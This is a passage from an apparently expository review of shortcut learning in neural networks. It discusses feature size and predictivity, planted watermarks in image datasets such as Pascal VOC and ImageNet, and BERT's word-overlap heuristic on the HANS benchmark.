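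The network receives a list of 100 numbers instead of these two. To make the list, the experimenters multiply each hidden number by its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions and add the two results. They can change a feature's availability at this stage in two ways:

- Amplification, the multiplication by a constant described earlier, makes one feature larger relative to the other.
- Nesting passes one feature's contribution through random nonlinear layers before the addition, so a network must undo those layers to recover it. Nesting the core feature leaves the shortcut relatively more available.

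The best classifier for the unnested data is a weighted sum of the inputs. Amplifying a feature does not affect the classifier's decisions, because the larger feature gets a smaller weight. The classifier uses both features, and with predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90 and a correlation of 0.6, it gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut before amplification.

To compare a network with this benchmark, Hermann and colleagues tested both on 900 points covering a grid of values for the two features. They scored each classifier's reliance on the shortcut, which is +1 if it follows the shortcut alone, −1 if it follows the core feature alone, and 0 if it uses both equally. Then

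shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

A positive value means that the network uses the shortcut more than its predictivity warrants. This is what the background gap could not show.

The standard network had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples. The preference for the amplified feature appears as a positive bias, which was 0.53 in one example network from the paper. The pattern was the same when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8.

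The bias depended strongly on nonlinearity. A linear network, which has no nonlinear function after each weighted sum, was nearly unbiased. Adding either of two common nonlinear functions produced a clear bias, even with a single hidden layer. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which the bias grew with depth, used an amplification of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85.

The amount of computation each feature requires cannot explain these results, because one weighted sum recovers either feature. Gradient descent is a more likely cause, since a larger signal changes the output more for the same change in a weight.

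### Larger objects and weaker backgrounds

An earlier study suggested that the same thing happens with images. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, found that convolutional networks prefer features with a stronger signal and less noise, whether the feature is a texture, a shape or a colour. When an image contained two objects with conflicting labels, the networks tended to predict the label of the object that covered more pixels.

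Hermann and colleagues represented their two hidden numbers as a circle and a square at random positions in an image, and coloured each shape according to its number. The circle represented the shortcut, and they varied its area from one to five times a base of 400 pixels. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was the worse predictor.

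This test does not separate size from amount of computation as cleanly as the test with lists of numbers. If both shapes use the same colour scale, a network can average the colour over the whole image, and the larger shape will dominate the average. To rely on the square instead, the network must first distinguish a square from a circle, which takes extra steps.

The experimenters then trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 Waterbirds images in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became a better predictor, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much faster than it would for the best classifier. They found a similar result with photographs of faces, where the label was "attractive" and the other feature was smiling.

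The benchmark is less convincing here than for the artificial data. It assumes that a classifier can identify the bird's category from the image almost without error, which a network trained from scratch on 1,200 images probably cannot do. If a network often misidentifies the bird, using the background can make it more accurate. Some of the apparent excess reliance on the background may therefore reflect the difficulty of learning to recognise birds.

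In the most direct test of the role of size, Hermann and colleagues changed the background's appearance while keeping how well it predicted the label fixed. Networks classified more birds correctly on mismatched backgrounds when the training images showed larger birds, or when the training backgrounds were partly missing, grey instead of coloured, noisy, or stripped of fine detail. Several of these changes had similar effects on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, where only a new final layer was trained.

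These changes may also affect how much information a network can get from the image. A grey background is harder to identify as water, and a larger bird shows more detail. The nominal predictivity stays the same, but the predictivity of what the network can recognise may change. The experiments still show that the share of training images in which bird and background match is not enough to predict which feature a network will use.

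Large backgrounds have an advantage in diffusion classifiers because of the scoring rule. These classifiers use an image generator to reconstruct a noisy version of the image under each candidate description, and choose the description with the smallest error. The error is a sum over pixels, so a large background contributes more to it than a small object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that the background accounted for more of the error than the object in every condition that included a background.

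### How much larger must a weaker feature be?

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition under which a network with one hidden layer relies more on the larger feature. They used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. Under this approximation, a trained network predicts the label of a new input from that input's similarity to the training examples, and the measure of similarity (the kernel) stays fixed during training. They derived the condition from how sensitive the predictions are to a slight rescaling of each feature.

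In a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to both features, whatever their sizes. In a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, they are more sensitive to feature 1 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications. The product aμ is the distance between the centre of a class and the midpoint between the classes, measured along that feature in the network's input. Better prediction and greater size both increase this distance, so one can make up for the other.

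Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90. The corresponding values of μ are 1.036 and 1.282, and their ratio is about 1.24. The shortcut therefore wins once it is more than 1.24 times as large as the core feature. The same calculation gives thresholds for weaker shortcuts:

| Predictivity of the shortcut | μ | Relative size at which it overtakes a core feature with predictivity 0.90 |
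|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.253 | 5.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.524 | 2.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.842 | 1.52 |
| 0.85 | 1.036 | 1.24 |
| 0.90 | 1.282 | 1.00 |

If the formula applied to photographs, a classifier would rely more on a background with a predictivity of 0.95 than on a bird with a predictivity of 0.99 once the background was only 1.41 times the bird's size.

These numbers are only illustrative. The derivation replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and lets the variance within each class shrink to zero, but the conversion from predictivity to μ assumes a variance of 1. If the variance were close to zero, the classes would not overlap and every feature would predict the label almost perfectly.

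Hermann and colleagues checked the approximations by fitting the true ReLU kernel to 50 examples per simulation, and the results followed the same pattern. But the check used a standard deviation of 0.01, and the class centres lay at least ten standard deviations from the midpoint before amplification. Both features were therefore practically perfect predictors, so the check is much stronger evidence for the role of size than for the trade-off between size and predictivity. In the theory, the two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, which establishes the direction of the bias but not its strength in a trained network.

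Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of small variance, because real images of the same kind differ a good deal. They analysed linear networks trained on a large cluster of examples that fit the shortcut and a small cluster of exceptions. In the simplest case, with the clusters at right angles to each other, the weight that the trained network gives to a cluster is

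w = πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m its distance from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with m = 1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If v is zero, both get a weight of 1. If v is 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17, so the shortcut has nearly four times as much influence as the exceptions.

This is compatible with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the two results measure different things. The formula of Lim and colleagues describes the best linear fit to the training data, so the shortcut reliance it predicts comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues measure bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier. A linear network can therefore use a shortcut simply because it is predictive, while a nonlinear network may also be biased towards it.

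Lim and colleagues also measured availability in real images, using a score for how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that a network learns fastest. In Waterbirds, labels that followed the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. In images of digits with a patch in the corner, the score rose as the patch grew from 1 to 49 pixels. This links larger features to faster learning, a link that must hold if the ease-of-learning explanation is right.

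### Features hidden under more layers

Unlike amplification, nesting changes how many steps it takes to extract a feature. In an appendix, Hermann and colleagues gave both features the same amplification and passed only the core feature through additional random layers. The networks preferred the shallow shortcut to the deeply nested core feature. They reported averages over three runs for different nesting depths and shortcut predictivities.

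We would expect this result if networks prefer features that take less computation, but also if they prefer features that are easier to learn. Each random layer adds a computation step and scrambles the feature further, so a network probably needs more examples to learn how to recover it. The experiment did not control separately for learning difficulty.

An experiment in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) comes closer to varying difficulty alone. It uses parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. Going from 8 bits to 16 makes the right half much harder to find, because the number of possible halves rises from 70 to 12,870, but it adds very little serial depth. Combining bits in pairs takes two steps for the 4 relevant bits and three for 8, and a wide enough network can compute either parity with one hidden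 layer.

With 8,000 training examples and no competing feature, both a plain feedforward network and a small transformer reliably learned parities on strings of up to 16 bits. Paren then added five short features with a predictivity of 0.6 each, while the long feature still predicted the label perfectly. When the short features had 4 or 6 bits, both networks struggled to use a long feature of 10 bits or more, even with ten times as many training steps. They still fitted almost all the training examples, presumably by memorising many of them.

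Since serial depth hardly varies here, ease of learning explains the failure better than ease of computation. But the comparison is flawed because the short features add as many as 30 bits to the input, so the networks also had more bits to search. Replacing the short features with random bits would show how much of the difficulty comes from the larger search and how much from the competing features.

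Amplification could also provide the missing control for nesting. Researchers could amplify the nested feature until networks trained on it alone learn as quickly as networks trained on the shallow feature alone. They could then train new networks on both features, with equal predictivity. If these networks still preferred the shallow feature, that would be evidence that networks prefer features that take less computation.

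## Watermarks and other planted marks

A watermark has nothing to do with the object in a photograph, so a classifier that relies on one is clearly taking a shortcut. Experimenters can also plant watermarks and choose how many there are and how well they predict the label. This makes watermarks useful for distinguishing between the three explanations.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image with fixed formulas and takes a weighted sum of the results. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for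 the deep network and 80.5% for the older design. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a category above all others.

The researchers then computed heatmaps showing which pixels contributed to each decision. Their method divides the score for "horse" among the pixels by passing it back through the classifier in proportion to what each part contributed. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a source tag. Nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of work with the dataset.

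Tests with edited images confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse. They also clustered the older classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs and found four strategies. It relied on the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, the horse with its rider, or the hurdles at riding events.

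Design and pretraining may explain why only the older classifier used the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that it represents each section of the image separately, so a mark that is always in the same corner gets its own inputs to the final sum. The deep network had already learned filters for horse-like animals from ImageNet. But the team had also fine-tuned it on the 2012 edition of Pascal VOC instead of the 2007 edition, so it may have seen the tag less often or not at all. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a deep network trained on the 2007 edition did use the tag, at least in the example shown.

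The older classifier could not have saved computation by relying on the tag, because it applies the same fixed steps to every feature. It may have had too few steps to recognise horses well, but that would be a limit on its ability rather than a preference for less computation.

### The carton watermark in ImageNet

Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" category have Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, found this watermark by clustering the heatmaps of a VGG-16 network. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, saw it in heatmaps of a ResNet-50 and measured its effect. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall.

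Li and colleagues overlaid six half-transparent Chinese characters on every validation image. With this watermark, ResNet-50 recognised 88% of the cartons, but its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. On average across the models they tested, accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points and overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points. Models with much more pretraining data relied on the watermark less, but they all still relied on it to some extent.

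The carton category probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, a much smaller change than the 26.7 points of accuracy it lost. The characters also cover part of the object, and they affect other categories. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random strings of characters to 998 images, ran 20 pretrained networks on them, and found that Chinese characters also reliably raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". But how much a network depends on the mark varies with the category. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) switched off the filters that responded most to the watermark in pictures of safes and found that they helped the network but were not decisive.

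The exact text matters less than one might expect. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* compares several watermarks on ResNet-50:

| Watermark | Fall in overall accuracy | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 points | 40 points |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | 6.1 points | 22 points |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 points | 34 points |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 points | 8 points |

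None of these is the name of a carton factory, yet all of them make the network more likely to recognise a carton. The network seems to have learned to detect dense writing of this kind in general rather than a list of names.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

The title of the paper by Li and colleagues refers to an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They argue that the same happens with shortcuts, so that reducing a network's reliance on one increases its reliance on others. To test this on ImageNet, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images in which they had altered one cue. The table gives all results in percentage points:

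| Altered cue in training | Accuracy lost to the watermark | Gain on cartons from the watermark | Accuracy lost on restyled images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Training with random watermarks greatly reduced reliance on the watermark and left the other shortcuts almost unchanged. Altering texture or background raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, which Li and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance on the watermark. This is weak evidence for their claim, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per category and the increase is therefore only three photographs.

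Their evidence from artificial images is much stronger. They pasted cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and put a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, next to each car. Background and object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. With ordinary training, a mismatched background lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and a mismatched object lowered it by 11.3. They then used the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the loss in the worst group, but gave it information only about the backgrounds. With this method, a mismatched background lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and a mismatched object lowered it by 26.9.

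This need not mean that the network came to rely more on the object. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that the network lost a cue that had been covering for its mistakes. Suppose the car adds 2 points of evidence for the right answer, the background 2 and the object 3, and that a mismatched cue counts against the right answer by the same amount. If only the object is mismatched, the total is

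2 + 2 − 3 = 1,

and the network is right. If training removes its use of the background, the total becomes

2 − 3 = −1,

and the network is wrong, although it gives the object exactly the same weight as before. When both cues are mismatched, the total improves from −3 to −1. So the worst case gets better while a milder case gets worse.

Alavi found this pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a "photostock" watermark. Randomising the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy on images with a mismatched watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and randomising the watermarks lowered accuracy on images with a mismatched background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% with ordinary training to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% with both.

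In another of Alavi's experiments, predictivity alone can explain a complete failure. A network learned to tell cats from dogs in small pictures, each with four planted marks: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark matched the label 95% of the time, while the animal alone allowed only about 73% accuracy. The network reached 99.2% accuracy on new images with the same mix of marks, and 0% when all four marks pointed to the wrong animal. If the marks vary independently, the best possible classifier would do much the same, because it would weight each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right. That weight is about 2.9 for a mark and 1.0 for the animal, so even a single mark would outweigh the animal.

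### Colour, digits and a bank of watermarks

A single mark that always looks much the same is short to describe, and a network can learn it and detect it quickly. We therefore cannot tell from the horse tag and the carton watermark which of these properties matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the digit study introduced at the start, comes closer to separating the properties because its watermark varies.

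Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Each image belongs to one of two artificial environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the second the colours are reversed. The rightmost column of 32 pixels contains a watermark, a random pattern of on and off pixels from that environment's own bank of K patterns. The watermark identifies the environment but not the label, so the network must combine it with the colour to get the label.

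The rule that minimizes the formula given at the start is the one that lets a sender transmit the labels in the fewest bits to someone who already has the images. The sender first transmits the rule, then the extra bits needed to recover the actual labels from its predictions. The total number of bits is called the two-part description length.

The first setting had no informative watermark. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time, and the digit always gave it. This is the setting where networks switched from colour to the digit as the data grew.

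In the second setting, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would be only 85% accurate. Colour and watermark together still predicted every label, including the flipped ones. Each environment had 50 patterns, for a total of 100.

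A small calculation shows when such a watermark begins to pay. If the digit predicts the label 85% of the time, each label still costs

−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.61 bits.

With the watermark rule, the labels cost nothing. Suppose that the digit rule takes 1,000 bits to describe (an invented figure) and that the watermark rule is a plain list with 33 bits per pattern, 32 for the pixels and one for the environment. The list then takes 3,300 bits. Ignoring the few bits needed to combine watermark and colour, the totals are:

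| Training examples | Digit rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,610 bits | 3,300 bits |
| 3,770 | 3,300 bits | 3,300 bits |
| 10,000 | 7,100 bits | 3,300 bits |

The watermark becomes preferable to the digit rule at about 3,770 examples. With 100 patterns per environment, the list doubles to 6,600 bits, and this point moves to about 9,180 examples. With ten patterns, the list takes 660 bits, and the watermark is preferable from the start.

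Marty and colleagues counted bits by adding up the excess loss, as described earlier, rather than by listing patterns. They measured this loss on images in which only one rule's features carried information. For example, if a rule's loss stays 0.1 bits per label above its final level for 10,000 examples, the rule's total is 1,000 bits.

To see which features a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded the loss of accuracy. In the second setting, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate amounts of data, after which the network relied more on the watermark. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. In the first setting, the switch to the digit came earlier when colour was a worse predictor. In the second, the switch to the watermark came earlier when the digit was a worse predictor and later when the banks were larger.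 Across all these variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

This strong result shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when several are present. But both numbers come from training the same kind of network on closely related images.

### A lookup that is fast to run

Marty and colleagues' design allows an inference about computation, though they did not measure it. A memorised bank of random watermarks is a small lookup table, which runs fast but needs a long description.

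A network can implement the lookup with one hidden unit for each pattern in one of the banks. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the 32 pixels and activates only if all of them match. The units work in parallel, and the next layer sums their outputs and combines the result with the colour. Doubling the bank doubles the number of units and the length of the list, but adds only one sequential step if the outputs are added in pairs. The networks in the study had two hidden layers of 256 units each, which is enough for this scheme even with the largest bank tested, 100 patterns per environment.

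Networks used the digit first and took up the watermark late, and later still when the bank was larger. A speed prior strong enough to matter here would have favoured the watermark lookup. If networks preferred features that take fewer steps, the size of the bank should have made almost no difference, and there would be no obvious reason to use the digit first, since recognising a handwritten digit probably takes at least as many steps as matching a fixed pattern.

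Description length and ease of learning both predict the delay. A longer list takes more bits to describe, and a network has to see a random pattern before it can learn which environment the pattern belongs to. With 500 training images and 100 patterns, each pattern appears only about five times. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because it defines the length of a rule by how quickly a network learns it.

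A large lookup does use many units, but that cost, as noted earlier, is closer to description length than to speed.

A more serious limitation is that all the networks had just two hidden layers. A shortcut could save one or two layers at most, so a preference for fewer steps would have been hard to detect. A shortcut could save many more layers in a network with dozens of them, so a layer-by-layer study of planted digits in an ImageNet network, discussed below, is better suited to testing for this preference.

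## Word overlap in natural language inference

BERT, a language model from 2018, is larger than the networks in the digit study. Its standard version has twelve layers, and its best-known shortcut seems to need far fewer of them than the correct solution does. The shortcut appears in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The classifier answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier can get this pair right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

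### Three heuristics and a test for them

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three rules of this kind. The lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The subsequence heuristic does so when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent heuristic when it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. They counted how often each rule is right and wrong in MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs whose hypotheses were written by crowd workers:

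| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Training pairs that support it | Training pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

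Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so the counts in each row include those in the rows below.

These counts give lexical overlap a predictivity of 0.89, and the other two about 0.95. But only 0.6% of the training pairs have complete overlap. A network that answered "entailment" on all of them would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy, so training does very little to push it toward a better rule. The 261 exceptions are also weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a network could handle those with a second shortcut.

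McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out which rule a network had learned. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a network could not reject a hypothesis merely because it was implausible. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

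They trained four models on MNLI. The decomposable attention model (DA) matches words between the sentences but has no access to their order. ESIM reads the words in order, and SPINN combines them along a grammatical tree that it receives as input. BERT had already learned from a large body of text by filling in missing words, and the experimenters then trained it further on MNLI, a step called fine-tuning. The table gives each model's accuracy:

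| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did not share the models' bias toward "entailment". Crowd workers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, and three linguists averaged 97%.

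DA's result shows a limit on its ability, since a model without word order cannot tell "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT has access to word order but still got 0% on this kind of pair, in which the subject and object are swapped.

### A hundred training runs

The 0% turned out to depend partly on luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT differed. On new MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, some of their results diverged widely:

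| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Sentences with prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% |

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, and that BERT is equally likely to end up in any of them. Later work supports the idea of separate minima. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

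Results varied widely between runs even though the architecture, pretrained weights and number of layers were the same, so none of these settles whether a network will use word order. Networks therefore have at most a probabilistic bias towards shortcuts. The shortcut is the more likely outcome, since the average run got just 28% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, but a preference for easily computed features strong enough to override everything else would have produced much more uniform results. The spread also makes single runs poor evidence, because a 20-point gap between two architectures on these pairs might be due only to their random seeds.

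Nearly all the runs, however, failed on passives and subsequences. A passive pair such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" keeps the main words in the same order, and so does every subsequence pair. The better runs may have learned to compare word order without learning grammar.

### Adding counterexamples

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already shown that all four models could do better with different training data. After they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, BERT and ESIM scored 100% on nearly every part of HANS, though DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT often handled them anyway, scoring 97% on non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases. But when the added data included only entailed passives or only non-entailed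 ones, BERT got 0% on the other kind. It had apparently learned a new shortcut from the added data, giving every passive the same label.

How many counterexamples does it take? Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested two hypotheses about BERT's failure. Its pretrained representations might lack the necessary grammar, in which case it would need many examples of each construction. Or the grammar might be there but unused, because MNLI gives little sign that it matters. In that case a few examples of one construction should help with others too. They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled each original and its swapped version as a non-entailed pair. The best results came from these:

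| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, not entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| – subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| – relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| – passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent, not entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Overlap, entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

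Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The results are averages over 15 runs for each number of added pairs and 100 runs with no added pairs, so they do not depend on a single random seed.

The last row shows that part of the gain came from BERT answering "entailment" less often. Averaging accuracy on the entailed and non-entailed pairs corrects for this. With 1,215 added pairs, this average rose from 62% to 75% for overlap, but only from 52% to 54% for subsequences and from 56% to 58% for constituents. So BERT got better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed overlap pairs, but learned very little about the other two kinds.

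Min and colleagues conclude that the added pairs led BERT to use abstract grammar it already had, except for constructions such as passives. Most of their results also fit a simpler rule, which is to answer "entailment" only if the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise in the same order. This rule rejects swapped pairs but wrongly accepts non-entailed passives, subsequences and constituents, which are the cases where BERT still did badly. It also wrongly rejects entailed passives, and BERT's accuracy on these fell from 100% to 67%. But the rule cannot explain why BERT improved from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order stays the same.

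Predictivity explains the effect of the added pairs better than one might expect from their small number. The 405 pairs make up only about 0.1% of the training data, but MNLI contains few pairs of the relevant kind. If we leave out subsequences, lexical overlap has 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs, a predictivity of 0.82. Adding 405 contradicting pairs lowers this to about 0.60, and adding 1,215 lowers it to about 0.39. A classifier that chose features only by their predictivity would also stop relying on overlap at that point.

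### Extractability and evidence

The counterexamples do not explain why BERT relied on overlap when word order would have fitted the training data better. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that two quantities determine which feature a network uses. The first is the evidence against the shortcut, measured as the share of training examples that have the shortcut feature but not the core feature. The second is extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature from the network's representations.

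They measured extractability by description length, adding up prediction costs much as in the digit study, so a feature that a classifier learns quickly has a short length. They then compared the two features:

relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(core),

where MDL stands for minimum description length. A value above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract.

In their first experiment, a small recurrent network (an LSTM) classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, and the core feature varied:

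| Core feature | Description length (thousands of bits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two adjacent numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The shortcut and the core feature agreed in the original 200,000 training examples, and the experimenters replaced some of these with counterexamples. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the examples was enough to eliminate the network's errors. When the core feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

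This contrast is hard to explain by the amount of computation each feature needs. An LSTM reads the numbers one at a time, so it makes ten updates whichever feature it uses. Comparing the first number with the last means storing more information in memory and doing a few more operations at the end, but the description lengths differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Equality was hard for the network to learn from examples, even though it takes little extra time to check.

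Lovering and colleagues then turned to pretrained language models and the task of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 datasets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a shortcut such as sentence length or the presence of a certain word. For each dataset they found the smallest tested share of counterexamples at which a model classified almost perfectly. The table shows how closely relative extractability tracked this share across the datasets. The last column, from Lovering and colleagues' own summary of the paper, shows how closely it tracked the average F-score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms:

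| Model | Rank correlation with counterexamples needed | Rank correlation with average F-score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The negative correlations mean that a model needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even if the training data contained no counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every core feature almost perfectly on its own, so their failures on the combined datasets were not due to an inability to learn these features.

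These are good predictions for BERT and moderate ones for T5 and GPT-2, but they rest on 20 datasets from three areas of grammar. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They describe their method as probing, but they let all the network's weights change while it learned to detect a feature. Their measure is therefore close to a direct measure of ease of learning, and the results support that explanation almost by definition.

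*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied description-length probes to inference models trained with methods for reducing shortcut use, and found that lexical overlap and negation had become easier to extract. After fine-tuning, a network can evidently represent a shortcut clearly without relying on it for its answers.

In MNLI, the 261 contradicting pairs make up 0.07% of the training data, less than the smallest non-zero share that Lovering and colleagues tested. If their results hold for MNLI, BERT would learn to use word order reliably from so few examples only if word order were about as easy to extract as overlap. The pairs that Min and colleagues added raised the share to between 0.1% and 0.4%.

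### Answering without the premise

Inference datasets contain an even simpler shortcut, because the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that never saw the premise. On six of ten datasets, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Its accuracy was 69% on SNLI, an older dataset built from image captions, compared with 34% for guessing the most common label. On MNLI, the figures were about 55% and 35%.

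The crowd workers' habits explain much of this. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose. For a picture caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote the neutral hypothesis that she was doing it to help provide for her family.

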